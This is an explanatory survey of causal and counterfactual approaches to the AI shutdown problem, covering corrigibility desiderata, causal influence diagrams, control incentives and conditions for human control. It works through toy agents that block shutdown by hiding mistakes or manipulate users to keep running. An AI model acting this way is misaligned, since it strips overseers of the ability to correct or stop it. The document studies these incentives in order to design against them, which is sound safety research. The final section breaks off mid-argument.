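# Causal and counterfactual methods for designing agents that accept correction

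## The shutdown problem and the causal models used to study it

Oversight of an AI system is the means by which people watch it, correct it, change it or shut it down. Corrigibility is the property of tolerating or assisting such correction without manipulating the people who give it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named this property and narrowed it to a problem simple enough to study mathematically. Their shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down on request, neither prevents nor causes the request, and is otherwise useful. Shutdown is a crude form of correction, but they hoped that studying the incentives to escape it would help them understand the incentives to escape finer corrections. They did not expect anyone to install a literal shutdown button based on their equations.

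The shutdown problem belongs to agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised decision-makers. One approach is to represent the agent's decision in a causal model, a map of what affects what, and work out what the agent would do or gain if its influence on the overseer were removed.

### Why a maximiser of expected utility resists correction

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome, and a maximiser picks the action with the highest average. Suppose the function counts only cups of coffee delivered. A stopped machine delivers none, so anything that lowers the chance of being stopped raises the average. The machine therefore has a reason to avoid being stopped, even though the function contains nothing about survival. Stuart Russell's version, "You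 can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", appears on a tutorial slide in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023).

The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. Soares and colleagues argue that if an agent maximises U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise another function, U\*, it still evaluates the switch to U\* using U, and the switch scores badly. Understanding what the programmers intended does not help and may make things worse, since the agent now has a reason to make them think that U and U\* are the same.

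*ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for testing how AI systems respond to shutdown requests, repeats the common claim that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. Theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) support this claim. Alexander Turner and colleagues studied finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves step by step between a limited number of states and collects rewards. They proved that, under certain conditions, optimal policies tend to keep the agent's options open, which includes staying switched on. They also cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the results do not prove that a hypothetical superintelligent system will seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to using such theorems to predict behaviour, on the grounds that what most rearrangements of a value function would favour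 is little guide to how one particular agent will behave.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a different objection, that an agent may have several final goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. Self-preservation can serve one goal and damage another, so we can't infer what the agent will do without knowing its goals and their relative weights. Thorstad makes the same objection to a theorem by Elliott Thornley, who showed that under six assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the press, while an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the resulting prospects, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thorstad thinks an agent that cared about human wishes would violate this assumption once a human had asked it to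 stop. He compares such an agent to his dog, which drops something it found on a walk when told to, even though it would rather eat it.

This seems right as a criticism of claims about every possible agent. It has less force against the design problem. A designer who could count on the agent giving the right weight to people's wishes would have little need of an off switch, and the switch is there for the case in which the specification went wrong. (Thorstad's answer is that goals can fall well short of what we wanted without making an agent deaf to an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That is a reason to ask how strong the incentive is in a given design, as well as whether it exists.)

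### The 2015 criteria and their model

Soares and colleagues first described a corrigible agent informally, as having four properties. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least to report that they are broken. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself, and any new agents it creates must also be corrigible.

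Their formal model has three steps. The agent takes a first action a₁ from a finite set. It then makes one observation o, which may show that the programmers have pressed the shutdown button. Finally, it takes a second action a₂. For each first action, the agent has a probability distribution over observations, p(o ; a₁), and a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence.

The agent solves this backwards. For each pair of first action and observation it finds the second action that gives the highest U; call that A₂(a₁, o). Then it chooses the a₁ that maximises

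Σₒ p(o ; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o)).

The problem arises from p(o ; a₁), since the programmers decide whether to press the button after the agent's first action, which influences their decision. If the agent expects more utility when the button stays unpressed, any first action that makes a press less likely increases the sum, and the agent will give up some utility elsewhere to take such an action.

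The designers start with two functions. U_N is their first attempt at writing down their own goals, which may contain mistakes, and U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single U that meets five desiderata:

1. When the programmers press the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to bring about a press in some other way.
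4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only so far as these obey shutdown commands too. (A subagent is another system that the agent builds or employs, and that may go on acting after the agent has stopped.)
5. Apart from all this, the agent maximises U_N.

The paper tried several combinations, including one that compensates the agent for being shut down, but none met all five criteria. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still evaluates its own method against the same list. It claims that the method satisfies the first three criteria and the last, and it offers an extension for the fourth.

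Thorstad drops the third item from the list because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise end in catastrophe. The 2015 worry was about an agent that gains from being shut down but cannot reach its own shutdown button, and so might do deliberate harm to make its programmers press it. Both views can be right, because the two agents want to be shut down for different reasons.

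The fourth and fifth items conflict. Keeping every successor obedient takes time and effort that the agent could have spent on U_N, and the desiderata don't specify how much it should spend. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that put obedience above everything else might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down if asked. It is also unclear what U_S should reward. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, should it drop the controls of the heavy machinery as soon as the shutdown signal arrives, with people standing nearby? Should it first take down what it has built, which would keep parts of the agent running for days?

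### Conditioning, intervening and counterfactuals

*Causality*, a short introduction to causal models by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues for people who work on AI safety, uses the example of Mr Jones, who has a lawn and a sprinkler. The chance of rain on any day is 30%. Mr Jones turns the sprinkler on whenever it is not raining. The grass is green if it rains or the sprinkler runs, and not otherwise. This example is enough to explain every causal tool used in research on shutdown.

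A structural causal model has four parts, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- exogenous variables, which stand for outside influences that the model does not explain;
- endogenous variables, which it does explain;
- a function for each endogenous variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and its outside influence;
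- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

The dependencies cannot form a cycle. Only the exogenous variables, which are set outside the model, are random, and their values determine all the others. In the lawn example, rain is exogenous. The sprinkler's function is "on if there is no rain", and the grass's function is "green if there is rain or the sprinkler is on". The graph has arrows from rain to the sprinkler, from rain to the grass and from the sprinkler to the grass.

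Suppose a passer-by notices that the sprinkler is off. She knows Mr Jones's habit, so she infers that it is raining and therefore that the grass is green. This is called conditioning, because she learns the value of a variable and updates her beliefs about everything related to it, including its causes. In symbols, P(green | sprinkler off) = 100%.

Suppose instead that a neighbour shuts off the water supply without looking at the sky. The sprinkler is off again, but this time we can't infer anything about the weather from that. The neighbour has replaced the sprinkler's mechanism with the constant "off" and left the mechanisms for rain and grass unchanged. This is an intervention, written do(sprinkler = off). The chance of rain is still 30%, so P(green | do(sprinkler = off)) = 30%.

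Statistics on Mr Jones's lawn would not provide that second number, however many days they covered, because the sprinkler is never off in dry weather on an ordinary day. Calculating it requires knowing which mechanism the neighbour replaced. Hammond and colleagues point out that, in general, a joint probability distribution does not determine the effects of interventions. The same table of probabilities fits both a world in which sprinklers make grass green and one in which green grass turns on sprinklers.

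A counterfactual concerns one particular case. For example, if the sprinkler is on today and the grass is green, we can ask whether the grass would have been green had the sprinkler been off. Calculating the answer takes three steps.

1. **Infer the background.** The sprinkler is on, and it is never on in the rain, so the probability of rain today falls from 30% to 0.
2. **Change the variable.** Replace the sprinkler's mechanism with "off", and keep the background just inferred.
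3. **Recompute.** With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass is not green.

The probability that the grass would have been green is therefore 0. The intervention alone gave 30% because it concerned a day whose weather was unknown. The imagined change does not affect its own causes, so supposing that the sprinkler had been off does not imply that it rained. Counterfactuals can also be nested. A modeller can set a variable to the value it would have had under another action, so that the other action has an effect only through that variable.

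This approach requires the modeller to choose the variables and supply exact mechanisms, which are often hard to find out. A reader of *Causality* objected to the choice of variables with a story about a sensor that runs the sprinkler only when there is a violet cube on the lawn. He puts out a cube that looks violet to him, but its paint is a fine mixture of red and blue, which the sensor doesn't detect as violet, and a week later the grass is dead. The reply was that he and the sensor were using two different measurements, and so two different variables, and that natural language has the same difficulty. I think that is a fair reply for the sprinkler. In a shutdown problem, though, "the human's instruction" is one of the variables, and a design that protects the wrong measurement of it doesn't protect the instruction itself.

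So far we have treated Mr Jones as a man with a fixed habit, but a causal influence diagram lets us model him as an agent. It is a causal graph in which some nodes are decisions, some are utilities that the agent pursues, and the rest are ordinary variables. Rain stays an ordinary variable, the sprinkler becomes Mr Jones's decision, and the greenness of the grass becomes his utility. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe before deciding, so the arrow from rain to the sprinkler now means that Mr Jones can observe the rain before he decides.

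A decision node has no function of its own until the agent chooses a policy, a rule that says what to do for each thing it might observe. An optimal policy for Mr Jones is to turn the sprinkler on when it is dry, which is the habit he started with (what he does in the rain makes no difference to the grass). Adding the policy turns the diagram, together with its other functions and probabilities, back into an ordinary structural causal model, so everything above applies to it. The effect of an intervention can now also depend on whether the agent knows about it before choosing a policy. If someone lays plastic turf overnight, Mr Jones saves water only if someone tells him before he chooses.

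An agent's utility need not exist physically inside the machine. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, call it a kind of fiction. A system trained in advance may receive no reward once it is in use. Treating the system as a utility maximiser is justified to the extent that this predicts its behaviour.

### The robot example

This shutdown problem is small enough to work by hand. A robot has a task, and a human may ask it to stop. The robot first chooses whether to work, block or provoke. If it works on the task, the human requests shutdown with probability 0.5. If it blocks, it spends effort making a request less likely, for example by hiding its mistakes, and the probability falls to 0.1. If it provokes the human, the probability rises to 0.9. A robot that shuts down gets 0. A robot that continues gets 10 if it worked and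 9 if it blocked or provoked.

H is the human's instruction, with H = 0 for a request to shut down and H = 1 for no request. S is the shutdown event, with S = 0 if the robot and any subagents have shut down. In the basic version, a request cuts the power, so S always equals H and the robot's second action changes nothing.

| First action | Chance of a request (H = 0) | Reward if the robot continues | Expected reward |
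|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Block | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Provoke | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |

An ordinary maximiser compares expected rewards of 5, 8.1 and 0.9, and blocks. The result does not depend on these exact numbers. If blocking ruined over 40% of the task and left a reward of 5.6, the robot would still block, since 0.9 × 5.6 is slightly more than 5. With the original rewards, it blocks whenever the chance of a request while working is above 19%. Provoking has the lowest expected reward here, but the example includes it because it would become the best option if a designer rewarded the robot too much for shutting down.

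If the robot could ignore a request, it would have no need to block one. It would keep working whatever the human said and collect 10 for certain. It would no longer violate the second desideratum, but it would violate the first.

The diagram has five nodes. The first decision, D₁, is the choice between working, blocking and provoking. An arrow runs from D₁ to H because it changes the chance of a request. An arrow from H to the second decision, D₂, shows that the robot observes the instruction before it acts again. An arrow runs from H to S because the human can cut the power, and another runs from D₂ to S for versions of the example in which the robot decides whether to obey. S leads to the utility, U. D₁ also has an arrow to U because meddling lowers utility by a point whatever the human does.

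*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses the chain D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U as a template to define shutdown problems in general. In that paper U is the human's utility, while in the robot example it is the robot's own reward. The template separates the decision to obey (D₂) from the shutdown event (S) so that it can represent a robot that obeys but does not fully shut down, because it earlier built subagents that will not stop.

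The robot's first action therefore affects its reward through the direct arrow, which carries the penalty for meddling, and through H, by influencing the human. An ordinary maximiser adds up these effects regardless of route, so it favours blocking, which loses one point along the direct arrow but gains far more through H.

An obvious repair is to penalize the robot for blocking. In the example, any penalty above 3.1 works because it brings 8.1 below 5. Soares and colleagues thought this approach generally unsatisfactory. The penalty applies only to what the designer defined as blocking, so the robot still has a reason to look for ways to influence the human that the definition doesn't cover. They would rather not build a system that runs such a search at all, even if they expect the search to fail. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread,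 which would counteract the heating coil but wouldn't be a sensible next step.

The table of probabilities is enough to calculate the maximiser's sum, but not to answer every counterfactual question. Suppose the robot blocked, no request came, and we want to know whether the human would have made a request if the robot had worked. If the human's patience that day is a random number between 0 and 1, a request might come when the number is below 0.5 if the robot works, 0.1 if it blocks and 0.9 if it provokes. No request after blocking means that the number was above 0.1, so the chance that it was also below 0.5 is 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. If a separate and independent random number governs the human's response to each action, the table is the same but the answer is 50%.

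Counterfactuals can enter the design of such a robot in two places. One is the objective the designer writes, which may reward what would have happened under different circumstances. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a question-answering system whose forecasts can be self-fulfilling: if people trust its prediction that a share will be worthless in a week, the company may quickly go bankrupt. Armstrong proposed rewarding the system for how accurate its answer would have been if nobody had read it. Actual events then don't affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to steer them.

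The other place is the rule the agent uses to judge its own actions. Whatever its objective, the agent must estimate what would follow from each possible action, either by conditioning on the action, as if it were a piece of news, or by intervening. Suppose Mr Jones has to set the sprinkler before he knows the weather, and his records show that the grass was green every day, whether the sprinkler was on or off. If he conditions, leaving it off looks just as good as turning it on, and it saves water. If he intervenes, he finds that the probability of a green lawn is 100% with the sprinkler on and 30% with it off. Intervening is plainly right here. In other cases, philosophers disagree about which rule an agent should use (their rival answers are called decision theories), and an objective that makes one agent corrigible may fail in another that judges its actions differently.

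### How the causal approach came about

In 1951, Alan Turing discussed keeping machines in a subservient position by turning off the power at strategic moments. Carey and colleagues open their discussion of human control with this passage. The idea of changing a machine's objectives so that it leaves the switch alone came later.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. An intelligent system would take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed correcting the system's utility function so that it valued an explosion and no explosion equally, which would leave it no reason to interfere with the detonator. The correction works for any event with two outcomes and doesn't require understanding the rest of the system's goals. He advised tying the explosion to something like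 a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant.

An agent's own behaviour can influence a human's decision to press a button. When Soares and colleagues applied Armstrong's technique to a button in 2015, they found that the resulting agent had an incentive to arrange for the button to be pressed after bad news, as if that could keep the bad news from happening. They suggested that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but left the idea to future work. Jessica Taylor took it up in 2016, in a design that sets the instruction by intervention.

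Meanwhile, researchers at DeepMind were developing influence diagrams into a general tool for identifying incentives. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, showed how to tell from the graph alone which variables an agent could have a reason to observe or to control. *Agent Incentives* (2021) refined the analysis of control, using definitions based on nested counterfactuals. Carey and Everitt returned to the shutdown problem with these tools in 2023.

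Much of this work now goes under the name of the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members come from Google DeepMind, Oxford and several other universities. The group's series of posts, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, covers corrigibility among other subjects. In the introduction, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues explain that causality should matter here because we want agents that influence the world in good ways and respond properly to instructions, and influence and response are both causal notions. Carey and Everitt reviewed the proposals made since 2010 and found none that gave a system an incentive to accept correction across all the plausible toy examples.

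## When an agent has an incentive to control its overseer

The robot blocks because of what blocking does to the human, which is easy to see with three actions and a table of rewards. For a larger system, a designer would want a definition that isolates what an agent gains through one variable, and a way to look for such gains before knowing the numbers. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, supplies both.

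### The instrumental control incentive

The definition uses a nested counterfactual. Let D be the agent's decision, U its utility and X any other variable. X(d) is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. U_X(d) is the utility the agent would get if it made the same decision as it does now but X took the value X(d).

Say the agent has observed o before deciding. It has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some decision d,

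E[U_X(d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

under every optimal policy. In words, an optimal agent's utility would change if X took the value it would have had under another decision. The incentive is instrumental because controlling X is a means of getting utility.

In the basic version of the robot example, only the first decision matters, and the best choice is to block, for an expected reward of 8.1. If the robot still blocks and loses a point for it, but the human's instruction, H, takes the value it would have had if the robot had chosen to work, the chance of no request falls to 0.5 and the expected reward falls to 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. Because the two expected rewards differ, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on H.

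The missing 3.6 points come from particular days. In the first of the two models given earlier, where the human's patience is a random number between 0 and 1, blocking changes the instruction only when patience lies between 0.1 and 0.5. That happens on 40% of days, and each of those days is worth 9 points. (The other model of the human, with a separate random number for each action, also gives 4.5, because the average depends only on how often a request would have come.)

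An agent can have this incentive without acting on it. If the designer subtracts 4 points for blocking, the robot gets 4.1 for blocking and 5 for working, so it works. But if H took the value that blocking would have produced, the working robot would get 0.9 × 10 = 9. The incentive remains, and at 4 points it is slightly larger than before, which quantifies Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties.

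### A test that needs only the diagram

A diagram admits an incentive if some set of functions and probabilities that fits the diagram produces that incentive. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through X to a utility.

The test is sound, meaning that if no path leads from D through X to U, there is no incentive, whatever numerical values the model uses. If no path leads from D to X, then X has the same value under every decision. If no path leads from X to U, changing X does not affect utility. In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal.

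The test is also complete, meaning that wherever there is a path, some choice of numbers produces the incentive. For example, let D be 0 or 1, let every variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The best decision is then D = 1, which gives a utility of 1, and resetting X to the value it would have had under D = 0 lowers the utility to 0. So no test that uses only the graph can correctly rule out the incentive in more cases.

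The test therefore rules out an incentive when there is no path, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. The robot's diagram contains D₁ → H → S → U, so the test flags both H and S, and would do so even if the actual rewards made the robot indifferent to being shut down. A designer can remove the incentive by choosing rewards that cancel the gain, or by changing the objective so that effects along the path no longer count toward it. Later designs take up these two approaches.

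### Information, control, response and impact

Four other concepts are easy to confuse with this one. Value of information and value of control are decades old. Everitt and colleagues introduced the response incentive, and Carey's Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), added the impact incentive. The tests below apply to diagrams with one decision.

| Notion | Question about X | The diagram admits it when |
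|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it observed X before deciding? | X could still tell the agent something about the utility it affects, given its decision and its other observations |
| Value of control | Would it do better if it could set X itself? | A path runs from X to utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | Would its utility change if X took the value it would have had under another decision? | A path runs from the decision through X to utility |
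| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy make the decision depend on X? | A path runs from X to the decision |
| Impact incentive | Does every optimal policy move X away from where a baseline policy would have left it? | Paths run from the decision to X and from the decision to utility |

To check for value of control or a response incentive, the modeller first deletes any arrow into the decision from an observation that cannot help the agent.

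The human's patience shows how the first three differ. A robot that could see it in advance would block only when patience was between 0.1 and 0.5, and work otherwise, scoring 0.4 × 9 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.6 on average. That is half a point better than blocking without seeing it, so patience has value of information. A robot that could set the human's patience would put it above 0.5 and work, scoring 10, so patience also has value of control. But none of the robot's three actions affects patience, so it has no instrumental control incentive over it. Value of control covers everything an agent would benefit from controlling, including things it cannot affect.

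A response incentive can be good or bad. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the bad kind with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade, while gender affects neither. An accurate predictor therefore has a response incentive on race, even though it never observes race, but not on gender, which it does observe. Designers want an agent to have a response incentive on a shutdown instruction, because an agent without one can be optimal and still disobey the instruction.

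In our example, a robot that can ignore requests has no incentive to control the human, since it keeps working whatever she says. The designer can give the robot a reason to obey by making utility depend on the instruction. But once the robot's second action responds to H, the diagram has a live path D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U, and the robot may gain by influencing the human before she gives the instruction. Corrigibility is difficult largely because we want the agent to respond to the instruction without having any reason to control it, but obedience creates the path that makes control worthwhile.

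Impact incentives also cover effects that don't benefit the agent. Defining them requires a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold that the distance must exceed. Suppose the robot blocks by hiding its mistakes, which makes a maintenance log false, and its reward doesn't depend on the log. If the baseline policy is to work, there is an impact incentive on the log because the optimal policy falsifies it. However, there is no instrumental control incentive on the log, because correcting it afterwards wouldn't reduce the robot's reward.

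### Intentions and side effects

People judging an action usually ask whether a bad result was the agent's aim or a by-product. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, gave a formal test for this. The agent intended to affect a variable X if some alternative action becomes at least as good as the chosen one when X is fixed at the value the chosen action would give it, because the agent then has no further reason to prefer the action it chose.

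If H is fixed at the value blocking gives it, working yields 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the 8.1 from blocking, so the blocking robot intended to affect the instruction. If the log is fixed as false instead, working still yields only 5, which is less than 8.1, so the false log was a side effect.

Sometimes no single variable is enough to make the alternative as good. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and who would keep her money if she got only one of the three. Both papers therefore use a smallest set of variables that together would make the alternative as good, and count each variable in the set as intended. The newsletter that the donor also receives from the charity is not in the set.

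This calculation reverses the one for the control incentive, which kept the robot blocking but removed its influence on H. Carey calls Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version additive intent, because it adds the better policy's influence to the worse policy. He also defines subtractive intent, where the better policy would do no better than the worse one if it lost its influence on X. The robot has both, since 4.5 is below the 5 it would get by working. The fined robot works, so it has neither intent with respect to blocking. It still has a control incentive, because blocking would be worth only half a point if H were held where working leaves it.

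Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also defined intending a particular outcome, which has to be the best outcome the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues found a fault in this definition. Suppose an app's algorithm earns reward when a user watches. The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens but is beyond its control. The older definition attributes an intention to the algorithm only in that case. Ward and colleagues instead ask in which circumstances the outcome would have to be guaranteed for the alternative to be as good. When the alternative is working, the blocking robot intentionally prevents a request on days when patience is between 0.1 and 0.5, but not on days when no request was coming. Ward and colleagues also proved that the path test for control incentives is sound and complete for intention.

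Any such verdict depends on which alternatives the modeller considers and which variables the model includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was no job, he intended both results. If it was another job with the same pay, he intended only to impress her. The choice of variables matters in a version of the trolley problem where a man's body stops the trolley before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If it has one variable for both, that person intends the death too. So a diagram without a node for the overseer's beliefs can't show that the robot meant to deceive her.

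Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, which tests whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. This test doesn't require knowing the agent's utility. It agrees with their main definition if the agent is optimal under every such intervention and changes policy only for a strict gain. They applied it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent, trained with the coin always at the far end of the level, kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin right in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

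This test is harder to apply to language models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, or that naming it changed which goal determined the response. The intervention is informative only if it changes the outcome without changing the agent's beliefs or goals, which is hard to do by adding a sentence to a prompt.

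### A recommender that changes its users' opinions

Everitt and colleagues' test case is an algorithm that chooses posts to maximise clicks. It has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence those opinions, and clicks depend on both the posts and the resulting opinions.

The original opinions have value of information, because knowing them better would help the algorithm choose posts. They also have a response incentive, which the designers want, since posts should suit the user. They have value of control because some users are easier to please than others, but the algorithm cannot change what someone thought before it arrived. The influenced opinions, by contrast, lie on a path from posts to clicks, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive, an intention and an impact incentive. For instance, if emotional users click more predictably, the algorithm can get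 more clicks by showing posts that stir up emotion.

A designer can break the path by rewarding predicted clicks, calculated from a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user then earns nothing, and both the control incentive and the intention disappear. (The prediction has to be about the original user. A model trained on people who had already read a long run of posts would bring the influence back in, so Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting the clicks each post would get if offered on its own.)

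The impact incentive can remain after this repair, because the posts still affect both opinions and the reward. Carey points out that the most persuasive videos may be the ones a user would have clicked on anyway. If so, the algorithm shifts opinions as much as before, but by accident. Removing the incentive to control a variable is enough only when that variable is robust to unintended influence.

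One response is an impact measure, a penalty for moving opinions away from a baseline. Carey notes that this gives the algorithm a new control incentive, which is to hold opinions in place. That may be welcome if outside content creators are pushing users towards extremism. It is less attractive for a shutdown instruction, because it would give the agent an incentive to control its overseer.

Ward and colleagues' version of the recommender exposes a gap in the definition of a control incentive. Their user prefers comedy or drama and watches anything that matches that preference or is addictive. The algorithm knows the preference, so matching it and showing addictive content are both optimal. Suppose we add a variable for whether the user is hooked. A control incentive exists only if influencing that variable makes a difference under every optimal policy. It makes none under the policy of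 matching the preference, so there is no control incentive. Yet an algorithm that learned the addictive policy would be using addiction to get the user to watch. The path test still flags the variable, which is a reason to take its warnings seriously even when the calculated incentive is zero.

### Optimal agents, correct diagrams and single decisions

All these results assume that the agent is optimal and the diagram correct. Everitt and colleagues think designers often know the arrows, because they chose the objective and the inputs. Omitting an arrow is the most dangerous mistake, since the guarantee depends on the absence of a path. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is, and a fixed diagram poorly represents causal relationships that change over time.

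Even a careful modeller may find more than one reasonable diagram for the same system. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, a system that estimates how much reward will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It has an incentive to control its future state if it is modelled as an agent that pursues reward over time, but not if it is modelled as a component that only maximises the estimate. In the second diagram, its effect on the future is a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, and any harm it does is the same under either one. Methods for recovering a diagram from a real system reduce this ambiguity but do not remove it.

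The complete tests for control, response and impact incentives cover a single decision, though the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision. For separate decisions, Carey fixes the policy at all but one and analyses the remaining one. The result can depend on the policies he fixed. For example, the robot has an incentive to influence the human if its later policy is to obey her, but not if that policy is to ignore her. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that hold under all optimal policies, some optimal policies, all policies or some policies. The path test remains sound for all four, so if there is no path, there is no incentive in any of these senses.

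*MONA* (2025) applies the single-decision test to each action in a longer task. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards that follow its actions, with a method that optimises one step at a time and relies on an overseer's approval to account for the future. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. The short-sighted agent has one only on the state its action leads to and the two rewards for that step, one of which is the overseer's approval. The method therefore limits how far ahead the incentive extends, but the agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's judgement.

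*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses an older notion, strategic reliance, for models with several decisions. Decision A relies on decision B if changing the policy at B can make a previously optimal rule at A suboptimal. The robot's first decision relies on its second because blocking is best if the robot will obey, but otherwise it does best by working. Strategic reliance shows which decisions an analyst has to solve together, not what the agent gains by controlling H.

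The overseer also makes decisions, but an ordinary influence diagram models only one decision-maker and leaves out strategic interaction, as *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains. The robot example treats the human as a mechanism with fixed probabilities. Carey expects this simplification to cause errors in both directions. Treating the other party as a rational player could rule out some incentives that the single-agent test admits. It could also reveal new ones, because a player who knows another's policy can respond to the policy itself. For example, a human who has learned that the robot blocks might switch it off before its first action, and no arrow from D₁ to H represents that influence.

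## What it takes for a human to be in control

Removing an agent's incentive to control its overseer does little to ensure that she fares well, because a fault she never notices can hurt her whether or not the agent meant to hide it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt start with the human and ask which properties of the agent's behaviour and of hers guarantee that she doesn't end up worse off.

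In their version of the shutdown problem, U is the human's utility, measured so that 0 is neutral, and a policy is beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0. The modeller can give the variable H any function, so the human doesn't have to be rational and can be inattentive or easily led. The model has only one instruction, but a longer interaction can be treated as a series of snapshots, with everything the agent has done so far counting as D₁.

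The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. A user either values the conversation (L = 1) or doesn't (L = 0), and Carey's thesis treats the two as equally likely. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user. If it doesn't, she asks it to stop exactly when she doesn't value the conversation. If it does, she gives the opposite instruction. The chatbot then decides whether to stop. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0 to both.

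### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

In words, if someone set the instruction to "shut down", the agent and all its subagents would certainly stop.

The definition uses an intervention because a record of actual requests isn't enough to show that an agent responds to them. An agent that prevents every request has a perfect record because it never gets one to disobey. An agent that receives many requests can also have a perfect record without responding to any of them. Suppose a chatbot never manipulates anyone, can read the user's values directly, and stops exactly when she doesn't value the conversation. She asks it to stop on those same occasions, so P(S = 0 | H = 0) = 1, even though her requests have no effect on it. If we set H to 0 by intervention, the chance that she values the conversation is still 50%, just as shutting off Mr Jones's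 water left the chance of rain at 30%, so the chatbot stops only half the time.

Obedience is no use if the human gives the wrong instruction. She is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever continuing is worse in expectation:

if E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa], then H = 0.

Here pa stands for the information available to the human when she gives the instruction, and U_{S=0} is the utility she would get if the system shut down. The expectation uses the agent's actual policy, including what it will do later. She can request shutdown more often than necessary and still be vigilant, so someone who always requests it is vigilant however little she knows. Better information lets her be vigilant with fewer requests. The agent ensures vigilance if, under its policy, she is vigilant with probability one.

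An agent could still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it wires itself into a hospital's power supply, so that leaving it on is worth −50 and turning it off −100. A vigilant human leaves it on, and obedience never comes into play. Caution closes this loophole by requiring that shutdown have non-negative expected utility:

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. If the agent obeys only the requests that actually occur, they call the policy weakly shutdown instructable. Stopping the chatbot is worth 0, so all four of its simple policies are cautious, but they differ in whether they are obedient and whether they ensure vigilance.

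| Chatbot's policy | Obedient | User vigilant | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the user, obey | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, obey | Yes | No | −1/2 |
| Respect the user, do the opposite | No | Yes | −1/2 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | No | Yes | 1/2 |

The last row looks odd because a manipulated user counts as vigilant. The chatbot manipulates her into giving the opposite of the instruction she would otherwise give, then does the opposite of what she says, so it stops exactly when she would want it to. She therefore never fails to ask for shutdown when she needs to.

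### Why the three conditions guarantee benefit

Suppose the human could have some information on which continuing was worse than shutdown. Vigilance means that she asks for shutdown, and obedience means that the agent stops. But then the outcome just is the outcome of shutdown, and it can't be worse than itself. So whatever information she has, the agent's policy is at least as good for her as shutdown. Averaging over everything she might know gives

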